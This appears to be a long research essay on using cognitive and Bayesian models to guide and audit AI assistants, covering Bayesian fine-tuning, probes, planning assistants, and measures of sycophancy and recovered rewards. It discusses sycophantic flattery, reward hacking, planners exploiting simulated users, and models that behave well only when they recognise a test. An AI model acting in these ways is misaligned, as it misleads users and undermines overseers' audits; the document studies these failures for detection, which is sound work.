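The canoe-race program determines the system's answer every time somebody asks a question. The Bayesian Assistant and KTO's assumption about raters, by contrast, act only during training, and they affect later answers through the changes they made to the network's weights. Good recommendations don't prove that the network reaches them by tracking what the user wants.

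In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of the models from the flight experiment, mainly the versions of Gemma. They trained simple linear models, called probes, to recover the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities from this activity. The probes worked from the middle layers onwards in both fine-tuned versions, and worked better in the one trained on Bayesian guesses.

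They then changed the apparent belief to see whether the recommendation would change accordingly. They averaged the network's activity over 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed to, say, a strong preference for low prices, and blended this average into the network's activity during a different conversation. If the network uses its belief as the Bayesian Assistant does, its recommendation should change when the new belief favours another flight and stay the same otherwise.

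| Test | Taught with right answers | Taught with Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation agrees with the Bayesian Assistant's | 69% | 84% |
| Recommendation responds correctly to an altered belief | 52% | 77% |
| Agreement when ordinary code chooses the flight from the belief that the probes recovered | 78% | 86% |

The 52% is close to chance, so the model that learned from right answers apparently contained information about the user that did little to guide its recommendations. The other model's belief did guide its recommendations, though not completely. Blending in random activity of the same strength hardly changed its answers, which suggests the content of the belief mattered. But editing the network at a single point had no effect, so the belief seems to be spread over many places.

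The two models also made different mistakes. When the model with Bayesian lessons failed to pick the Bayesian Assistant's favourite flight, it gave an average probability of 52% to the second-best flight and 17% to the worst. The other model gave them 48% and 26%. A traveller would usually be much less disappointed with the second-best flight than with the worst.

In the bottom row of the table, an explicit calculation again performs the last step. This improves the Bayesian-taught model by only two points, but a developer might still want a rule that applies to every recommendation the assistant makes. The rule would still rely on the network's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

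### Planning for a user, and for people who disagree

An assistant that takes many actions needs to plan as well as infer, and it may face far more possible goals than CLIPS could check one by one. AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2025, works in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build something without being told the goal. It searches ahead through possible moves, as AlphaZero does in chess, using a neural network to predict what the person will do next and how much each result is worth to them. In tests, it did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning, and people needed fewer actions to finish a building with its help.

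The hand-built part here is smaller than in CLIPS. The designers specify that the two players share a goal and that only the person knows it, and learning fills in most of the rest. But the assistant still needs a model of the person to practise with. A simulated builder who plans perfectly never misplaces a block, so an assistant that practises with one gets no practice at recognizing a misplaced block. A network that imitates recorded players will make such mistakes, but it may behave strangely when the assistant does something the recorded players never faced.

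Planning for one person also leaves out everyone else the plan affects. Resource-rational contractualism, a 2025 proposal by Levine and colleagues, would have an AI system approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach under suitable conditions. Working that out in full would usually take too long, so the system would use quicker rules when they are good enough and think harder when they are not. An office assistant that books meeting rooms could usually give a room to whoever asked first. If somebody needed the room for a medical emergency, the assistant could work out what everyone would have agreed to. The proposal takes from cognitive science the idea that people save mental effort in similar ways. How well it constrains the system depends on how well the system judges which cases are unusual and who counts as affected.

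### When the program describes the wrong situation

When a program determines the answer, its mistakes carry over into the answer. Wong and colleagues read Llama's programs and found several mistakes. In one tug-of-war scenario, Kay wins the first match but pulls a shoulder muscle that limits Kay's strength from then on. The programs often failed to apply such an injury only to later matches. A program that also weakens Kay in the first match will overrate Kay's strength, because it models Kay as having won while injured. The programs handled this correctly only after the researchers supplied ready-made functions for "before" and "after".

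A program with such a mistake still runs and gives a precise answer, and the system's final check was only whether the program ran. Anyone who reads the code can see the mistake, which is an advantage over a mistake hidden in a network's weights, but nobody will read a new program for every request. A developer could instead have the language model write several programs and check whether they disagree. This would catch some mistakes but miss any that all the programs share, and Wong and colleagues found that their programs varied less than people's ways of thinking about the same race. The programs closely followed the examples in the prompt, and the language model had difficulty producing new concepts.

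Wong and colleagues hope that larger models, or models trained to write such programs, will do better. That seems likely, given how much language models have improved at coding since Llama-3.1. It also means the constraint's reliability comes from scaled learning, which somewhat weakens the case for it as an independent safeguard.

A program can also translate every word correctly but fail to reason about the speaker. Collins, Wong and colleagues, in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, acknowledge that rational meaning construction does not yet include the rich reasoning about other minds that people use to communicate. If Kay's best friend says that Kay hardly slept, a listener may suspect an excuse, but the canoe-race program accepts the remark as fact. This gap is serious for an assistant because users often phrase requests according to what they think the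 assistant already knows. CLIPS does model a speaker's choice of words, but only within its small puzzle worlds.

If a program gives ordinary events a very low probability, it may be missing a cause. The canoe-race method discards every run that contradicts the evidence, so a program without the relevant cause may discard almost all of them. A high discard rate is a reason to check the program, but it doesn't prove there is a mistake. One of the correct tug-of-war programs gives an athlete a 5% chance of a shoulder injury in any match, so a report of an injury rules out 19 runs in 20, before counting those that contradict the match result.

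Unlike a fixed cognitive model, this architecture can rewrite its program in response to a new fact, but only if somebody mentions that fact. If nobody says that Kay was exhausted, the probability that Sam is strong stays at 0.67.

### When later training undoes the lesson

A model that learned from the Bayesian Assistant can lose what it learned. Qiu and colleagues did the Bayesian training last, on models that had already learned to follow instructions, so their experiment does not show how well the skill would survive further training, which a commercial assistant would probably receive. There is some reason to worry, since post-training makes language models less human-like, and the benefit of pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI shrank after the models were trained as assistants. But neither finding concerns Bayesian teaching, so its effects may fade at a different rate.

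A developer could easily detect the loss on flights by rerunning the simulated users after each stage of training and measuring agreement with the Bayesian Assistant. Detecting it in web shopping would be much harder because there is no exact Bayesian model for comparison. The developer could still check whether recommendations improve as the assistant sees more of a customer's choices. But if they don't improve, the assistant may have stopped learning about customers, or these customers may be hard to predict.

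The obvious remedy is to mix Bayesian examples into the later training. Another is to keep an explicit calculation in the finished product, as in the bottom row of the table from Tsvilodub and colleagues. Their probes would also need checking, because the calculation relies on their readings, which could become inaccurate if later training changes how the network represents its beliefs.

### When the assistant optimises a simplified user

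The Bayesian Assistant scores a flight by multiplying each feature by the weight the user gives it and adding up the results. This may describe people well enough when they choose between three ordinary flights. But suppose a user's choices suggest that they will accept an extra hour of travel for every $10 saved. The assistant would then prefer a 30-hour journey for $20 to a six-hour flight for $300, because it saves $280 and the 24 extra hours count as only $240. A user who would travel one more hour to save $10 may still be unwilling to spend a night in an airport.

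An assistant that sees only three sensible flights will rarely make this mistake, but one that searches every possible connection will make it often, because a simple formula is most likely to be wrong about extreme options and can also give them the highest scores. One sign of the mistake is that the model's estimate of the user's satisfaction keeps rising as the search gets wider, while the user rejects more of the recommendations. AssistanceZero runs a similar risk, since a planner can learn to exploit the habits of its simulated partner. Tests with real people are the best check, and Laidlaw and colleagues ran one.

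Defenders of explicit models have two good replies. First, a reward model that nobody can read has the same problem, and its developer cannot look up the formula and see that it treats the thirtieth hour like the seventh. Second, planning under uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to be careful. If it assigns some probability to the user hating long journeys, it may ask before booking one, and it should treat a refusal as evidence about what the user wants.

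How much the refusal counts depends on how error-prone the assistant thinks the user is. In the corridor example, suppose the observer is already 98% sure that a person wants coffee, and the person then steps towards the tea. With β = 2, the probability of coffee falls to 87%. With β = 0.5, it falls only to 97%, because the observer attributes the step to carelessness. An assistant that expects its users to make many mistakes could dismiss their corrections in the same way. To prevent this, its designers would have to make another assumption about people, that an explicit "no" deserves much more weight than a stray step.

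## Whether cognitive models make learned systems easier to understand and audit

The Bayesian Assistant's formula shows how it weighs an extra hour of travel against $10. A large language model has no such formula to read, but an auditor can fit one to the model's answers by inferring which goals would have led a person to give them. This method applies inverse planning to a language model instead of a person, and its most developed example is about tact.

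### What to say about a one-star cake

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy and colleagues use a model of human polite speech that Erica Yoon and colleagues published in 2020. In the model's scenario, someone who has baked a cake asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker privately rates the cake from one to five stars. The speaker wants to tell the baker the truth, make the baker feel good, and come across as suitably honest or kind. These three goals have weights that add up to 1.

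utility of a reply = information weight × log(probability that the listener infers the true rating) + kindness weight × stars the listener expects + presentation weight × log(probability that the listener infers the intended balance)

The intended balance runs from 0, for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind, to 1, for one who wants to seem purely informative. The softmax rule turns the utilities into probabilities, so the model also has a consistency parameter.

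In an invented example with only two replies, a consistency of 1 and no presentation goal, the cake deserves one star. If the speaker says "terrible", the baker gives one star a probability of 0.7 and expects 1.3 stars. If the speaker says "amazing", the baker gives one star a probability of 0.02 and expects 4.6 stars.

| Reply | Log of the probability of one star | Expected stars | Utility with information 0.8, kindness 0.2 | Utility with information 0.2, kindness 0.8 |
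|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | −0.36 | 1.3 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| "Amazing" | −3.91 | 4.6 | −2.21 | 2.90 |

With the first pair of weights, the probability of "terrible" is exp(−0.03) / [exp(−0.03) + exp(−2.21)], or about 90%. With the weights swapped, it is about 13%. An auditor works in reverse, inferring the weights from how often a language model picks each reply.

The presentation goal helps explain less direct replies. Yoon and colleagues found that people asked to be both informative and kind tended to describe bad work with phrases like "not amazing". A baker who hears this learns that something went wrong and that the speaker was trying to be nice about it.

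### Reading the weights off a language model

Murthy and colleagues gave language models the scenarios that Yoon and colleagues had given people, about things such as cakes, poems and presentations. For each rating, the language model had to choose among four descriptions, such as "good" and "amazing", and the same four with "not" in front. Thirteen scenarios, each with 10 combinations of names, gave 130 answers per rating. The researchers fitted the politeness model to 80% of the answers and kept the rest for testing.

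They also had to find out how each language model interpreted the words, so they asked it a separate yes-or-no question about whether a speaker with a given private rating thought the cake was, for example, "not good". The answers determine what a literal-minded listener would conclude from each reply. A statistical program then used Bayes' rule to find the combinations of weights, intended balance and consistency that best explained the replies, starting with every combination equally likely.

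The original model assumes that human speakers need slightly more effort to say "not amazing" than "amazing" because it has an extra word. Murthy and colleagues dropped this assumption because a language model choosing from a list saves no effort by picking the shorter option.

They tested closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no, low and medium reasoning budgets. Without any instructions about tact, the intended balance was 0.23 higher (more informative) at the low budget than with no reasoning, and 0.21 higher at the medium budget. But within each family, the no-reasoning setting used a different model from the other two settings, such as ChatGPT-4o instead of o4-mini, so the difference may come from something other than reasoning. The low and medium budgets used the same model, and their results did not differ significantly.

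Changing the prompt is a cleaner test because the auditor knows which way the weights should move. Prompting for informative feedback raised the information weight and the intended balance. Prompting the model to make someone feel good sharply lowered the balance in every model family, and prompting for both goals produced a balance in between. The same goals changed people's behaviour much less, with an intended balance of 0.49 when they tried to be informative and 0.37 when they tried to be kind.

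The feel-good prompt also produced a pattern that Murthy and colleagues had proposed as a signature of sycophancy. The presentation weight was high and the balance leaned toward seeming kind, but the weights on information and on kindness itself were low. So far, this signature has identified models instructed to please. The researchers suggest trying it next on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

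An experiment with open models tracked the weights through training. It covered eight configurations, combining two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), two feedback datasets and two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. A dataset that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on kindness, and one that emphasised truthfulness led to more weight on information. But Qwen kept a higher information weight than Llama throughout, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. A developer who wants a franker assistant may therefore gain more from changing the base model than from collecting new ratings. The experiment may understate the effect of feedback, though, because each run made only one pass through the data, and all of them began with a similar round of fine-tuning.

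### Other explanations for the same answers

On the held-out answers, the politeness model had a mean squared error of 0.03 with fitted parameters and 0.06 with parameters drawn at random. Fitting the parameters helped, but the comparison included no rival model. A cruder rule that contains no goals, such as "describe the cake as one star better than it was", might have predicted the replies equally well.

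Even within the politeness model, different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In the cake example, an information weight of 0.8 with a consistency of 1 gives "terrible" 90% of the time, as does a weight of 0.64 with a consistency of 2. An auditor who inferred the first pair would report a blunt speaker, while one who inferred the second would report a more even-handed speaker who rarely strays from the better option. A five-star cake helps separate them, because honesty and kindness then both favour "amazing" and any other reply must come from inconsistency. Murthy and colleagues used all five ratings for every model, which makes this confusion less likely.

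More ratings would not reveal a goal that the formula leaves out. Suppose a language model calls bad cakes terrible because its developer trained it to sound like a professional critic. The formula includes only three goals, and sounding like a critic is not one of them, so fitting it to the ratings will produce a high information weight. The language model might still be much less frank about a user's business plan, where critics have a different style.

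In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) checked a similar kind of model more thoroughly. In their game, players sample four buttons that show red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after 2 to 15 samples the player has to name the 90% button. A first red from button A raises the probability that A is the 90% button from 25% to 37.5%, while a first green lowers it to about 6%. The researchers fitted parameters for how players remember earlier evidence, how closely their final choice follows it, and which buttons they favour regardless of the evidence.

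They simulated players with known parameters and confirmed that the fit could recover them, although the memory parameter was hard to estimate for players who chose almost at random. They also compared the fitted model with a different but weak baseline, each player's usual button frequencies. The fitted model predicted unseen choices better for people, for an ideal player and for all 36 language-model settings.

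In the game, extended reasoning reduced the language models' losses from drawing poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced their losses from choosing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. A developer who saw only the success rate, and not this audit, would not know that the models still gathered evidence badly.

### Sycophancy as a departure from Bayes' rule

The usual test of sycophancy is to state an opinion and see whether the language model changes its answer. But an opinion can be evidence, so this test can count a reasonable change of answer as sycophancy. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing a model's answers with one another.

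Suppose a language model reads half of a negotiation and puts the probability of a deal at 0.40. Asked about a possible event, the buyer raising the offer, it gives a probability of 0.6 if there is going to be a deal and 0.2 if there isn't. Bayes' rule then fixes what the model should answer once the buyer has raised the offer:

P(deal | higher offer) = 0.6 × 0.40 / (0.6 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 0.67

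Atwell and colleagues ask for this probability under three conditions: the prompt contains no opinion, a named third person expects the outcome, or the user expects it. The answers might be 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85, with the first close to the Bayesian value. The user's opinion then moves the answer 0.64 further in log-odds than the same opinion from a third person. Atwell and colleagues use this difference to measure sycophancy. The method doesn't require knowing whether the deal went through, so it also works for moral judgements and other questions without an agreed answer.

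| Shift in log-odds towards the stated opinion | When a third person holds it | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on its most Bayesian answers | 0.66 | 0.12 |

A shift of 1.16 would raise a probability from 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.08 would raise it from 50% to 52%. The usual test would have overstated GPT-4o mini's sycophancy, because most of the model's shift happened regardless of who held the opinion.

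Flattery can lower a model's Bayesian error. If a model had answered 0.50 in the negotiation and the user's opinion pushed it to 0.65, flattery would have brought it closer to the Bayesian value of 0.67. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in models that react too little to evidence. Their Bayesian value also leaves out the user's opinion, although a user may well know more about their own negotiation than a stranger does. The comparison with a third person can't distinguish a model that flatters the user from one that takes this knowledge into account.

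The last row of the table shows the risk of training a model on the standard used to audit it. Fine-tuning nearly removed the user's special influence, but the model then moved a long way towards anyone's opinion. A developer who tracked only the right-hand column would have missed this shift and reported a great success.

### Flattery or credulity

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think instead that language models accept users' false claims because they give too much weight to assertions in general, and that the wish for approval explains less than people assume. They gave two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) factual questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party,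 which agrees with Atwell and colleagues. But they followed it far more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

The researchers then told the models that either the user or only an independent grader of factual accuracy would see the answer. An assistant that agrees in order to please should agree less when the user won't see the answer. The difference in agreement between the two conditions was small, although separate checks showed that the models understood the instruction and could act on it.

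Rival cognitive models can explain why a language model agrees with its user. It may have a high presentation weight, or it may be generally ready to believe what the prompt asserts. These explanations call for different remedies, but a test that only counts agreement can't distinguish them. Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions much less often than Sonnet 5 (21% versus 78%), but it also adopted suggestions from credible sources much less often (27% versus 98%). Half of all these suggestions were correct, so part of what looks like resistance to flattery in Opus 5 is a general tendency to reject suggestions, including correct ones.

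These results concern facts, while the cake scenarios concern feedback on someone's work. Shapira and colleagues did not find consistent evidence that the two kinds of sycophancy share a mechanism. An assistant whose politeness profile looks reassuring could still accept a user's mistaken claim about a medicine.

### Recovering the reward behind the behaviour

Some auditors do without psychological theory and try to recover the reward that training instilled. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic text. For each model, they then fitted a reward function that scored its outputs after this training higher than its outputs before. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

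Many reward functions fit the same outputs, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a probability distribution over reward functions, using the same softmax rule as an ordinary reward model.

The distribution should narrow as the auditor adds outputs. If it widens, the new evidence may conflict with the old, or the reward model may have the wrong form. The auditor also inserts irrelevant keywords, which should make a sound reward estimate less certain but may make one that relies on a shortcut more confident. Finally, the auditor can train the original language model on the recovered reward and check whether it behaves like the audited one. Bou and colleagues report that this training reproduced the reduction in toxicity.

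A narrow distribution shows that the outputs fit one reward under the assumed form, but not that the form is right, and Bou and colleagues fixed the consistency in advance. They also knew the true reward, because they had chosen the toxicity classifier that supplied it. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no known reward to compare the result with.

The recovered reward can also be hard to understand. Joselowitz and colleagues chose a simple weighted sum so that people could interpret each weight, but the weights apply to a network's internal features, few of which have an obvious meaning. To address this, *IR³* (2026) recovers a separate reward network and uses interpretability tools to find the features in it that correspond to reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted). The auditor must then explain a second network, though it may be simpler. A politeness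 model is less flexible, but its few parameters have names from the start.

### How much language models resemble the people in the theory

Fitting a theory of human speech to a language model makes most sense if the model behaves like people do. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in September, is the broadest test of this. It contains 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on everyday reasoning about objects, people, causes and blame. The researchers gave these experiments to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026, with closely matched instructions and response options for people and models.

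Researchers measured how much of the variation in people's average answers each language model's answers could account for. As a benchmark, they estimated how well people's answers agree with each other.

| Type of experiment | Best language model | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 59% | 93% |
| Images | 58% | 95% |
| Video | 43% | 92% |

Larger open models matched people better in all three formats. Once Wu and colleagues took size into account, newer models had a clear advantage only on video. Progress was also much slower than on tests of mathematics, science and coding, perhaps because a computer can check answers in those subjects during training.

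Poor data does not seem to explain the gap. The team repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the original averages, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers accounted for 62%. The models also did not differ from people simply because they were more accurate. On the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, Gemini scored 73% and people scored 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

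For an auditor, the variation between experiments matters more than the average fit. The same language model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another, sometimes within a single paper. A good fit in an experiment about cakes is therefore little reason to expect one in an experiment about apologies, so auditors need to check each cognitive model separately. CogGym's overall scores don't show which part of people's reasoning a language model lacks. Many of the individual experiments could show this, but Wu and colleagues leave that analysis to later work.

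### Tests that a model can recognise

The politeness model chooses among eight fixed replies, but an assistant in a conversation can also praise the icing, ask about the oven or change the subject. Murthy and colleagues tried having language models write the replies. The smaller models did not produce a set covering the full range from awful to excellent, and using the probabilities of these replies in the politeness model caused further problems. CogGym's experiments also have a single turn, so they cannot detect an assistant that holds its position at first but gives way when the user repeats the claim.

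Fixed formats are also easy to recognise. When Wu and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the materials from published experiments and asked which papers they came from, it gave the exact title for 29 of 175. Recognition had no significant relation to how well its answers matched people's, so memorised results probably didn't inflate the scores. But a model that behaves well only under observation could recognise a test without knowing the paper, because a star rating followed by eight lettered options already looks like one.

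An auditor can disguise the test by hiding the question among requests from real users. But the politeness model needs a list of alternatives to calculate anything, and the more natural the setting, the harder it is to say what they were.

### Looking inside, or sending another model

Weights on honesty and kindness can describe a language model's behaviour even if nothing inside the model corresponds to them. Guiomar and colleagues looked for a connection in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and then, around the eleventh sample, began to favour A. Their fitted model implied that the language model would switch to A when it reasoned at length and stick with C when it reasoned briefly. Its internal activity roughly matched this, moving from the region associated with C to the region associated with A only when it reasoned at length. The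 researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation from one illustrative game. The flight-booking models are a reason for caution, because one of them contained information about the user that had little effect on its recommendations.

In two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' false claims and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new kinds of pressure, while general ability stayed about the same. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched again using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. A fitted formula could not have established this link between sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections, because finding it required changing the network.

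In the same study, probes, which read patterns of internal activity, and steering vectors, which alter them, worked less reliably when the questions or wording changed. Such methods also require access to the network's internals. Shapira and colleagues could run behavioural tests on four frontier models but had to study mechanisms in much smaller ones. Developers can look inside their own models, but a regulator or customer often has only the answers. In principle, internal evidence could expose a model that gives good answers for bad reasons, which behavioural evidence can't do as long as the answers stay good.

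A developer can also have one language model audit another. The auditing model can hold long conversations, invent situations, follow up on suspicious replies and test thousands of variations overnight. It might find that an assistant flatters users only when they mention being tired, a pattern no one would have written into a formula. This approach gains the most from scale, since a better language model is usually a better auditor, but its judgments are harder to check. Someone still has to decide what counts as sycophantic, and an auditor trained on similar data may miss the same things the assistant does.

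The two kinds of audit can work together. A language model could search widely for situations in which an assistant's tact seems to fail, and researchers could then test each one in a controlled experiment and fit a cognitive model to the results. The automated researchers that trained fixes for ten alignment failures needed a benchmark for each failure. A weight from the fitted cognitive model could serve as one, as long as another test checks that the training has not just moved the problem elsewhere.

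### How far the bitter lesson applies

Cognitive models are better protected from the bitter lesson when they are used for auditing than in their other jobs. The politeness model doesn't have to write good replies, so the language model it measures can become far more capable without making it obsolete. The audit needs only 130 short answers per rating, plus the yes-or-no questions. Because the formula is fixed, a fall in the information weight between versions of an assistant means that the assistant's answers have changed. This is an advantage over a learned auditor, whose verdict could change after an upgrade because of either model.

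People have to be able to understand an audit, unlike the winning systems in Sutton's examples, because a developer has to act on it and an outsider may want to dispute it. A network that predicted every reply perfectly would forecast better than the politeness model, but its owner would still have to work out what its predictions show about honesty and kindness.

The lesson still applies to coverage, because each cognitive model handles one kind of situation and people bring assistants a great many kinds. If researchers must write a new model for each, learned auditors will find most of the problems first. Automation can reduce this disadvantage. Wu and colleagues use an AI agent to convert psychology experiments into a common format, and a researcher checks the result. Each conversion takes about an hour. Systems like CogFunSearch could also propose the formulas. The theories would then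 come from scaled learning, and the hand-built approach would contribute only the requirement that people can read them.

Theories made for people may also stop fitting language models. For now, larger language models resemble people more closely on CogGym. But if later ones learn less from human writing and more from trial and error, they may trade off goals that no psychologist has described. A politeness model would still return three weights that add up to 1. Its error on held-out answers might rise, which is a good reason to always report the weights with that error and a rival model's error.
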